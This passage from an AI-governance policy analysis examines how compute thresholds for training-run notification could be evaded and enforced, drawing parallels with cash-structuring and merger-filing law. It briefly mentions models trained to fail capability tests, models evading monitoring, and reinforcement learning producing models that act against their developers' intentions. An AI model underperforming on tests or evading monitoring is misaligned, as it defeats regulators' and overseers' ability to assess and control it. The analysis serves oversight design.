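Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of finding unauthorised training or data centres into three groups. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some depend on the hardware. A national regulator can use many of the same methods and can compel access by law. But few of them exist yet in a form that would reveal an unreported run:

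| Method | What it can show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Power data | How large a data centre is and how steadily it runs | EU energy reports for sites of 500 kilowatts or more |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and electrical equipment | The images, but they can't show what chips are doing |
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Proposals, and some American export reports |
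| Purchase and rental records | Spending that a developer's notices don't explain | Company accounts and providers' invoices |
| Whistleblower rewards | Runs that employees know about | A model in American money-laundering law |
| Challenge inspections | Chips, job logs and saved models | Proposals |

#### Power and satellite images

Electricity demand can help a regulator find an unreported run, because all training needs power. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s. If each uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, they need 38 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes. A new site with that demand is hard to hide from the electricity company or from satellites. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs only 3.8 megawatts, which a factory might use, and a developer could put the chips in an existing building. Runs of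 either size will need less power as chips become more efficient.

The EU already collects some of this information for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues note that owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. That is enough power for about 385 H100s, which would take about two years to reach the European threshold, so the rule covers nearly any single site that could sensibly be used for such a run. But the reports are annual, so a regulator might receive the figures for a 100-day run long after it had ended, and the figures don't distinguish training from ordinary cloud work.

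Intelligence agencies could look for unreported training runs abroad, where a regulator has no power to demand reports. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that they develop ways to monitor AI computing without another country's help. But an agency may be reluctant to let a regulator use its findings in public, because that could reveal how it obtained them.

#### Chip registries and purchase records

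A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands. The regulator could compare the chips sold with the chips in declared data centres and ask about the difference. This works only if the records are very complete. If manufacturers had sold three million chips, the 2,900 H100s needed for a 100-day run at the European threshold would be about 0.1% of them. Broken, stored and resold chips could easily account for more than that. For a run at the American threshold, the missing share would be about 1%, which a regulator with a good registry might notice.

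The United States already has some of the information a chip registry would need. IFP urges BIS to maintain its visibility into chip sales. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers if the exporter reports the transaction. These reports show where chips went when they were sold. A registry would also have to track later sales and include spot checks, which Heim and colleagues recommend for data centres' declarations as well.

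Financial accounts may be the cheapest evidence for a regulator to collect. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 2,900 H100s for 100 days costs about $14 million. A developer that has spent this much without reporting a large run may have a good explanation, such as a busy service for customers, which an auditor could check against the company's revenue and user numbers. Comparing the developer's accounts with the cloud provider's invoices would also reveal work that only one of them had recorded. These checks need no new technology, but they do need a law that lets the regulator see both companies' records.

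#### Whistleblowers and inspections

Employees know things that meters don't record, such as why the company chose a particular size of run. A large training run involves engineers, data-centre staff and people who approve the spending, so a company that wants to conceal it has to trust all of them. An AI law could reward any of them who report it. American law already rewards people who report money laundering, and Congress increased the rewards in December 2022, according to Egan and Heim.

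An engineer may know that a run is large but not whether the company reported it, because lawyers handle the notices and most of the staff never see them. The regulator could give each notice a number and require the company to show it to everyone who works on the run. An engineer who had seen no number would then know to ask, and could ask the regulator in confidence if the company's answer was unsatisfactory. Without something like this, rewards might mainly produce tips about runs that the regulator already knows about.

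Tips, accounts or power data can justify a challenge inspection. Inspectors can count chips, examine job logs and ask to see saved versions of a model. They are unlikely to catch a run by looking at the hardware, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing, and a developer can copy a finished model elsewhere much faster than an army can move its tanks. The inspection therefore has to establish what the chips did before the inspectors arrived. A fixed annual quota of inspections would be a mistake, as it is in the Vienna Document, because the regulator could run out of visits before it had a good reason to make one.

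A developer can delete or alter its own logs, but not the electricity supplier's bills. A run at the European threshold, using 2,900 H100s for 100 days, consumes about 9 gigawatt-hours. Heim and colleagues caution that power use doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work a chip does, and idle chips use electricity too, so an inspector can't convert a bill directly into FLOP. But if the logs account for only half of the electricity, the inspector can ask what used the rest and has a reason to examine the dates when the discrepancy arose.

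## Would a trigger other than training compute be harder to evade?

The law's trigger is the number of operations used in training. Those operations require chips and power, so rental records and electricity bills can reveal an unreported run. A law could instead use another trigger, such as a developer's spending or the abilities of its finished model. A useful trigger for early notice would be known before training, verifiable by outsiders and hard to manipulate.

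### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute does better on these points than any other trigger. A developer can estimate it from its plans, and a cloud provider can verify it without learning trade secrets. If a developer cuts its compute to stay below the threshold but keeps the same methods, it will get a weaker model, which normally poses less risk. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, and to decide on most safety measures after testing what a model can do.

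Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case the same year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument that risk depends partly on how people use a model, and that better data, fine-tuning and new model designs can improve a model without a matching increase in compute. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The primer also warns that thresholds could lead developers to game the number instead of reducing risk.

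That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a law would count operations and not parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Still, it lost to a model trained with about a fifth of its compute, which is a real counterexample. The primer's claim that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds was also wrong, since Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month, was well above the European one.

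### How far compute has weakened as a measure

Heim and Koessler expected better methods to erode the link between compute and ability gradually. If developers need three times less compute each year for the same result, a model that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 would take far less by December 2026, 3.1 years later:

10^26 ÷ 3^3.1 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

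That is below even the European threshold. With twofold yearly progress, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, the figure is 1.2 × 10^25, and with sixfold progress it is 4 × 10^23. Three years of erosion can make a fixed threshold miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover, though the erosion may be gradual.

Training after pre-training can also make compute a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count because it needed little compute, at most about 14 per cent as much as pre-training in nearly all the cases they knew. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper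 figure is above California's threshold.

More recent evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general ability rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before. The acceleration came in 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. These new methods are a likely explanation, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused the acceleration.

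On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. A commenter adds that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10^26. Even so, the number of models above the American threshold could be much lower than past growth in compute suggests.

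*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss strong models. He said regulators should also look at what models can do and how much they speed up research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

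The technology investor David Sacks objects to a draft federal bill that uses the same threshold and that he says Anthropic wrote. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes a post in which he predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Many start-ups can indeed afford the roughly $14 million it takes to rent chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP. But if the bill covers only large developers, as Anthropic's recommendation does, most of those start-ups would be exempt.

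This evidence is a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years. Whether it is also an argument against compute depends on the alternatives:

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can an outsider check it? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, within a margin of error | Yes, from rental and power records | Split or relabel the work |
| Development cost | Roughly | Yes, from accounts | Get chips at a discount, or book costs elsewhere |
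| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Delay sales, or give the model away |
| Research spending | Yes, for the whole company | Yes, with an audit | Book research as ordinary operations |
| Measured capability | No, only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model | Test the model badly, or train it to fail the test |
| Number of users | No | Partly | Reach users through other companies' products |
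| Size of cluster | Yes | Yes, at large sites | Use several smaller clusters |
| Perplexity | No, only as a forecast | Only with access to the model before reinforcement learning | Change the training so that the score looks worse |

### Money as a trigger

A threshold based on development cost would exempt cheap models automatically. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill valued the computing at average market prices for cloud services. This was sensible because a cloud company that has invested in a developer can rent chips to it for almost nothing, and a developer that owns its chips can spread their cost over many years.

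A cost threshold based on market prices also covers fewer runs as those prices fall. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100 chip, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price dropped below $1.43 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and SB 1047 would no longer have covered it. Better chips and training methods would lower the cost of a given model, so a cost threshold would become outdated even faster than a compute threshold unless legislators kept lowering it.

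Revenue is much harder to manipulate than training compute, because auditors and tax authorities already check it and few companies would turn away customers to avoid a filing. The three American state laws use revenue to identify large developers. But a revenue trigger can miss a company that trains a very large model before it has sold anything, or a government laboratory, which may never sell anything.

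Spending on AI research is a better guide than training compute to what a company is about to do. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) suggested it as a possible trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper in which they argue for regulating companies instead of models. Many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally, rather than from a single training run. A company also couldn't avoid such a rule by dividing training among several models, because it would be covered however it arranged the work.

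A developer could try to lower its reported research spending by booking engineers' time as customer support or by paying a partner to do the research. The regulator could compare the developer's filing with its tax credit claims and its statements to investors, where companies often want research spending to look high. If the developer gave the tax authority a much larger figure, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference.

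The main weakness of any company-based trigger is that it doesn't show when a run starts. A company that spends $2 billion on research every year could start its largest run in March or October. The trigger can determine which companies must report, but the law still needs a measure of run size to determine which runs they report.

### Capability and users

Legislators care about compute mainly because it helps predict what a model will be able to do. Measuring ability directly would avoid the problems of efficiency and late-stage training, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler therefore exclude capability tests as a first filter. A developer could forecast the result, but it would be judging its own forecast, and a developer that expected a low score would have no reason to contact the regulator.

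A developer could also easily make a model score below its ability on tests by giving it unhelpful instructions, too little time or no access to the tools it needs. Honest testers often do this by mistake. An outside tester with full access could correct for much of this, but the regulator can't send one until the developer has reported the model.

A possible compromise is *effective compute*, the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the developer's methods are. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its methods are nine times as efficient as those of a reference year, the effective compute is 7.2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Epoch AI uses statistics on leading models to separate gains due to better software from gains due to more compute. That works for an industry-wide trend, but an individual developer's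 efficiency is one of its most closely guarded secrets, and the developer itself would supply the estimate.

User numbers measure how many people a faulty or misused model could affect. They come too late for notice of a training run, and a model that a company uses only internally has almost no users. The count can also be ambiguous. If a bank builds a model into an app with five million customers, the developer could report one user or five million. User numbers make more sense as a trigger for further duties after release.

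An owner can check a cluster against a size limit before any training starts, and the limit applies whether the work is pre-training, reinforcement learning or data generation. But a regulator mainly learns from registration where large clusters are, not whether anyone is training a model on them.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity is a way of expressing loss. For each token in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss for that token is −ln *p*, and

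perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 10 per cent, its loss is about 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At 20 per cent, its perplexity falls to 5, which is better because lower perplexity means more accurate prediction.

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). In their proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

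Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, calls the proposal a way of "saying there are no limits". That is harsh for an opening proposal, but a company couldn't yet use the proposal to decide whether to stop a run.

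Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the model's perplexity stays about the same. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks. The first is that loss in pre-training doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives his figures for four OpenAI models in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal measure of general ability:

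| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. A compute count that includes reinforcement learning, like those in Europe and California, would at least capture the extra compute, although it might still understate the gain in capability.

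Kaplan's second objection is that perplexity is easy to game. While sacrificing almost nothing, a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model remains just as strong. For instance, it could save some of its best data until after the measurement. Under a compute threshold, a developer that wants a lower compute figure normally has to train less or find a better method.

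Some other tricks would be easier to prevent. A developer could raise its model's perplexity by dividing the text into longer tokens, even though the model predicts the text equally well. If a text has a total loss of 4,000, dividing it into 2,000 tokens gives an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, while dividing it into 1,600 longer tokens gives an average of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Measuring the loss per character removes this difference. The regulator would also have to choose the text and keep it secret, so that no developer could train on it or pick a text its model predicts badly.

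The third objection is that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies delayed by the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

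This third problem is much smaller for notification than for a limit, because a developer that gives notice is allowed to continue pre-training. Perplexity is still a poor trigger for early notice. Developers can forecast it from smaller runs, but outsiders can't check the forecast without the developer's data. It would be more useful as a figure that developers add to their notice once pre-training ends. An unusually low perplexity for the declared compute would suggest that the developer had found a much better method or had left some compute out of its count.

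Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last three cover more of what a regulator cares about, but a developer can measure them only once it has a model to test.

### Requiring one trigger or both

A law can combine two triggers in two ways. It can cover a developer that meets either of them, or only one that meets both. The American state laws take the second approach for their heavier duties, which apply to developers above both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The difference matters most for companies that are large by one measure and small by the other:

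| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Covered | Covered |
| New company with $3 billion from investors | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Established company with efficient methods | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with a small sales-forecasting model | 10^20 | $50 billion | Not covered | Covered |

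The new company can easily afford its run, which would cost about $280 million at the same rental price. In California it would escape the duties of a large developer, including the regular summaries of risks from internal use, without hiding or splitting anything, because a company with no product has almost no revenue. If it kept the model in-house for two years and had no serious incident, the state might hear nothing.

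Suppose a developer above both thresholds could get below the compute threshold at a cost of *c* and below the revenue threshold at a cost of *r*. If the law requires both triggers, the developer can choose the cheaper way out:

cost of escape when both are required = the smaller of *c* and *r*

cost of escape when either suffices = about *c* + *r*

For the new company, *r* is zero, so it can escape the first rule without giving anything up. To escape the second, it would have to train a smaller model. The established company in the table is in the opposite position because its efficient methods have already reduced *c* to zero.

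The second rule's drawback is that it covers any large business with a small model, such as the supermarket. Adding a minimum amount of compute would solve this. A law could cover every developer above 10^26 operations and lower the threshold to 10^25 for companies that have more than $500 million in revenue or spend more than that on AI research. This would cover both the new company and the established one, but not the supermarket or most start-ups. If a regulator wants to add duties later, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used.

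### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk when its training compute falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

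Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, compute, test results and the number of registered users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A developer could try to influence any of these figures, but it can't know how much weight the Commission will give each one. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore a less reliable way to avoid the Act's heavier duties than it would be under a fixed threshold alone.

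But this power doesn't give the Commission early notice, because a developer has no duty to report a model below the threshold. Designation works best for models already on sale, such as a small model that turns out to be exceptionally good at finding security flaws.

Letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold also makes the law less predictable. A company might plan to train a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, budget for no systemic-risk duties, and learn a few months after release that all of them apply. It can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons and no earlier than six months after the decision. A large company can keep lawyers and testers ready for this, while a start-up may have to delay its next product.

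The Commission could reduce the uncertainty while keeping its power to designate models. It could publish its reasons for each designation, allow a fixed period to comply, and tell developers in advance how it would treat a planned model, as tax authorities do for planned transactions. It could also announce that it won't normally designate models below a lower limit, such as 10^24 FLOP. Small developers could then expect not to be designated, and those just under the main threshold would have a reason to ask how their model would be treated before they started training.

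## Which legal rules and penalties deter deliberate avoidance?

A determined developer may find an arrangement that the drafters of even careful compute-counting rules didn't foresee, and adding a rule for each new arrangement can take years. An anti-avoidance clause can cover such arrangements in advance, whatever their form. The United States has long applied such rules to cash deposits and corporate acquisitions.

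### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports in criminal and tax investigations. If a customer makes several deposits in one day, the bank must add them together. It doesn't have to combine deposits made on different days, so a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday triggers no report.

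That customer may still have committed the crime of structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, enacted in 1986, forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a report. An offender can go to prison for up to five years, or ten if the offence accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Unlike the bank's duty to report, which depends only on the amounts, the customer's guilt depends on purpose, so two people can make identical deposits and only one of them be guilty.

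According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by the inspector general for the US tax authority (TIGTA), the government must prove that a customer structured the transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and meant to prevent the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court also required proof that the customer knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by deleting the word "willfully" from the offence, so ignorance of the law is no longer a defence.

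The government could also take the money without convicting anyone. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needed probable cause to seize an account, and the government could then keep the money by showing only that a violation was more likely than not. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the government had kept $17.1 million in legally obtained money across 231 cases, or about $74,000 per case. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that 91 per cent of the 278 investigations in which auditors could determine the source involved legally obtained money.

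Structuring is an offence even when the money was legally earned, so a legal source doesn't prove that the owner was innocent. But the IRS relied mainly on patterns of deposits, and a shop that takes in $9,000 a day produces a suspicious pattern without intending to avoid reporting. Agents usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing these seizures when the money came from a legal source, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015.

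An AI regulator could make the same mistake with compute records. A company whose budget allows about 9 × 10^24 FLOP per model might train several separate models of that size, each just below the European threshold. The pattern would justify questions, but the regulator should hear the answers before it imposes a fine.

### Deals arranged to avoid a merger filing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify US antitrust agencies of mergers above a set size and wait 10 to 30 days before completing them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), usually called Rule 801.90, requires the agencies to disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation" and to look at the substance of the deal.

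In the late 1980s, some investors had an investment bank buy shares on their behalf. Together, the investor's and the bank's shares exceeded the threshold, then $15 million, but the law did not combine them because the two were separate companies. A side agreement let the investor take over the bank's shares later. The agencies treated the bank as the investor's agent and brought several cases. One investor, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's analysis, *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

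In a later and much larger case, Toshiba needed cash before its financial year ended in March 2016 and couldn't wait for approval to sell its medical business to Canon. A newly created company bought all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid roughly $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take control later. Formally, neither purchase required a filing. The agencies argued that Canon had bought the business in March, and Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

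Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reduce the rule to whether the benefit that motivated the deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a legitimate reason for wanting its money early, but could get it early only by delaying the filing. A company that chooses a structure to save tax, and avoids a filing by accident, doesn't break the rule. An investor who really buys less than the threshold amount doesn't break it either, even if the purpose is to avoid review.

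HSF Kramer doubts that one question is enough and draws several warning signs from past cases, including a buyer who acts for someone else, payment in full before the filing, and ownership that changes again after the agencies approve the deal. The firm also considers a deal between two chip companies, Nvidia and Groq. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired many of Groq's key employees. Neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring requires a filing. Two senators suggested in March that Nvidia had arranged the deal to avoid filing, but HSF Kramer sees none of the warning signs, since Groq stayed in business and can still license its technology to others. The dispute concerns a merger filing, so it isn't evidence that an AI developer has arranged a training run around a threshold.

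### What companies did when they no longer had to report

In 2000, Congress raised the merger filing threshold from about $15 million to $50 million, effective in early 2001. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change and data on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 to measure how much the duty to report had discouraged mergers between competitors.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 2001 would also pick up the ups and downs of the economy. Wollmann therefore compared mergers within one industry with other mergers, and newly exempt mergers with those that were always large enough to require a filing:

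effect = (A − B) − (C − D)

A is the change after 2001 in newly exempt within-industry mergers, and B is the change in other newly exempt mergers. C and D are the corresponding changes for the large mergers. Anything that affected all mergers equally, or all within-industry mergers equally, cancels out.

After the exemption, notifications fell by 70 per cent and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. The exemption led to about 324 extra mergers a year between companies in the same industry, according to Wollmann's online appendix (2018). The acquired companies had average revenue of about $15 million, so over ten years the extra mergers affected roughly $50 billion of output.

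Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but argues that the study doesn't show any harm. The study's industry categories are much broader than real markets, and the agencies blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after it, too few to reveal an effect. Companies might also have preferred small deals because the legal fees were lower. Wollmann had conceded that harmful mergers couldn't be distinguished from useful ones in the data.

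Research on kidney dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt dialysis mergers reduced quality, and that requiring notice of all dialysis mergers from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis is an unusually clear case because patients can't easily travel far for treatment.

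The law no longer required the companies in Wollmann's study to file, so they were responding to the loss of scrutiny rather than evading a rule. AI developers might respond the same way if a legislature raised a compute threshold. The effect would probably be smaller, because a merger filing starts a waiting period and can lead the government to sue, whereas a developer that reports a training run is allowed to continue.

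### Looking for a cluster just below the line

*Bunching* is an excess of cases just below a threshold. To measure it, a researcher first estimates how many cases would fall there if the threshold didn't exist, usually by drawing a smooth curve through the numbers further away on both sides. The excess is then

(observed cases − expected cases) ÷ expected cases

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more American mergers in a narrow range below the line than the curve predicts. An excess of 40 per cent would mean, for example, 70 deals where the curve predicts 50.

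The cluster of deals just below the filing threshold could have innocent causes, so the researchers tested whether it was tied to the filing rule. The threshold changes every year, and the cluster moves with it, according to their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021). They found no such cluster among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt. These checks make a coincidence unlikely. Deals just below the threshold also more often included jobs for the seller's managers and later payments that depended on results, which gave the buyer more freedom in valuing the deal. Some companies may therefore have moved part of the price out of the figure that counts toward the threshold, much as a developer might relabel part of its training.

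Wollmann warns that round numbers can distort this kind of measurement. The data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million but only 31 in four nearby ranges, because people prefer round prices. AI developers also choose round numbers of tokens or chips, but these seldom produce a round number of operations, so the problem should be smaller for training compute.

A bigger problem is that outsiders have to estimate most developers' compute. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Errors of that size would spread a real cluster of models just below the European threshold across both sides of it.

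There are also too few large models. If a range should contain *N* models, chance alone typically moves the count by about √N. For an excess of 40 per cent to be twice as large as that,

0.4 × N = 2 × √N, so N = 25

A researcher would need about 25 expected models in a narrow range just below the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found only just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Published estimates might reveal very heavy bunching, but they would not reveal a few developers who each stopped short of the threshold.

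Developers near the compute threshold may also disclose the least. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that companies kept the price secret in about 60 per cent of American mergers. After the merger-reporting threshold rose, deals with secret prices became nearly 50 per cent more common relative to deals with published prices. Lawyers had advised clients that an announcement could draw the antitrust agencies' attention. A regulator that collects exact compute totals in confidence would be much better placed than an outside researcher to look for bunching.

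Even a real cluster of models below a threshold wouldn't show who had broken a rule. A developer can lawfully train a smaller model, and better methods can bring its total below the threshold without the developer intending to avoid the rule. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 operations but recommends a threshold ten times lower, which a developer trying to stay exempt would be unlikely to recommend.

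### An anti-avoidance clause for training runs

A short clause for AI could borrow from both fields:

> (1) If a developer, alone or with others, arranges training or related computing, and a main purpose of the arrangement is to avoid or delay a notice, this Act applies to the substance of the work as if the arrangement did not exist. (2) A decision to use less computing on a model is not such an arrangement. (3) Before imposing a penalty, the authority must prove that purpose and consider the developer's explanation.

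Paragraph 2 protects a developer that trains a smaller model, just as merger law protects an investor who buys fewer shares. Paragraph 3 responds to what happened to bank customers.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and passes it to a separate company, which adds another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. Before the work began, the two companies signed an agreement that the developer would pay all the costs and buy back the finished model at a fixed price. The second company brings no data or expertise and takes no risk. It has the same role as the investment banks in the 1980s, and the only benefit of using it seems to be a lower compute count. Under the clause, the authority would ignore the handover and require the developer to report the full amount.

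Now suppose the developer publishes the same model, and a medical software company it has never dealt with downloads it and adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training on medical texts. The numbers are the same, but nobody arranged anything to avoid a notice, so the clause doesn't apply.

An effects test would treat both cases alike, because it asks only whether a model has passed the threshold without a notice:

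| | Purpose test | Effects test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a buy-back agreement | Notice due, and a penalty possible | Notice due |
| Two unconnected companies | No notice | Notice due from the second company |
| Evidence needed | Contracts, messages, payments and timing | Compute records |
| Likely mistake | A guilty developer goes free for lack of proof | A harmless project has to file a form |

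The effects test is better for deciding whether someone must file, since a mistake leads to little more than an extra form. A count over a model's whole lineage is already an effects test. Purpose should matter mainly for the penalty, where a mistake can cost an honest company a great deal of money. Banking law does the same, using a daily total to decide whether a report is required and a purpose test to decide whether someone has committed a crime.

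The notification duty itself still needs the purpose clause where the counting rules have a gap. Under the European guidelines, for example, a developer could publish a synthetic dataset solely to avoid counting the compute used to generate it. The clause would require the developer to count that compute, but it would not affect a university that published its dataset for others to use.

### When hiding pays

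For a company that cares only about money, hiding a run pays when

gain from hiding > chance of detection × penalty

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of

10% × $1 million = $100,000

For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent is $600 million, and the expected cost is

10% × $600 million = $60 million

Whether either fine is enough to deter a company depends on what it gains by hiding. If a notice takes 330 hours of work a year, as the Commerce Department's estimate implied, it costs about $50,000 at $150 an hour, and even the $1 million fine would deter. But if giving notice also triggers $5 million of testing and security work, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter even a company certain to be caught. The $600 million fine would deter it at any chance of detection above 0.8 per cent.

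Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so these figures are upper limits. Canon and Toshiba together paid less than 0.1 per cent of the price of their deal in penalties. However, a company that conceals a run also has to pay for the concealment and may lose customers and investors.

Fining honest developers by mistake also weakens deterrence. If the authority fines 2 per cent of them, the expected penalty for evasion in the example exceeds the expected penalty for honesty by only 8 per cent of $600 million, or $48 million. A larger fine would restore the difference but do more damage to every developer fined by mistake. Better detection and a fair hearing don't have that drawback.

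### Fines and powers in the European Union

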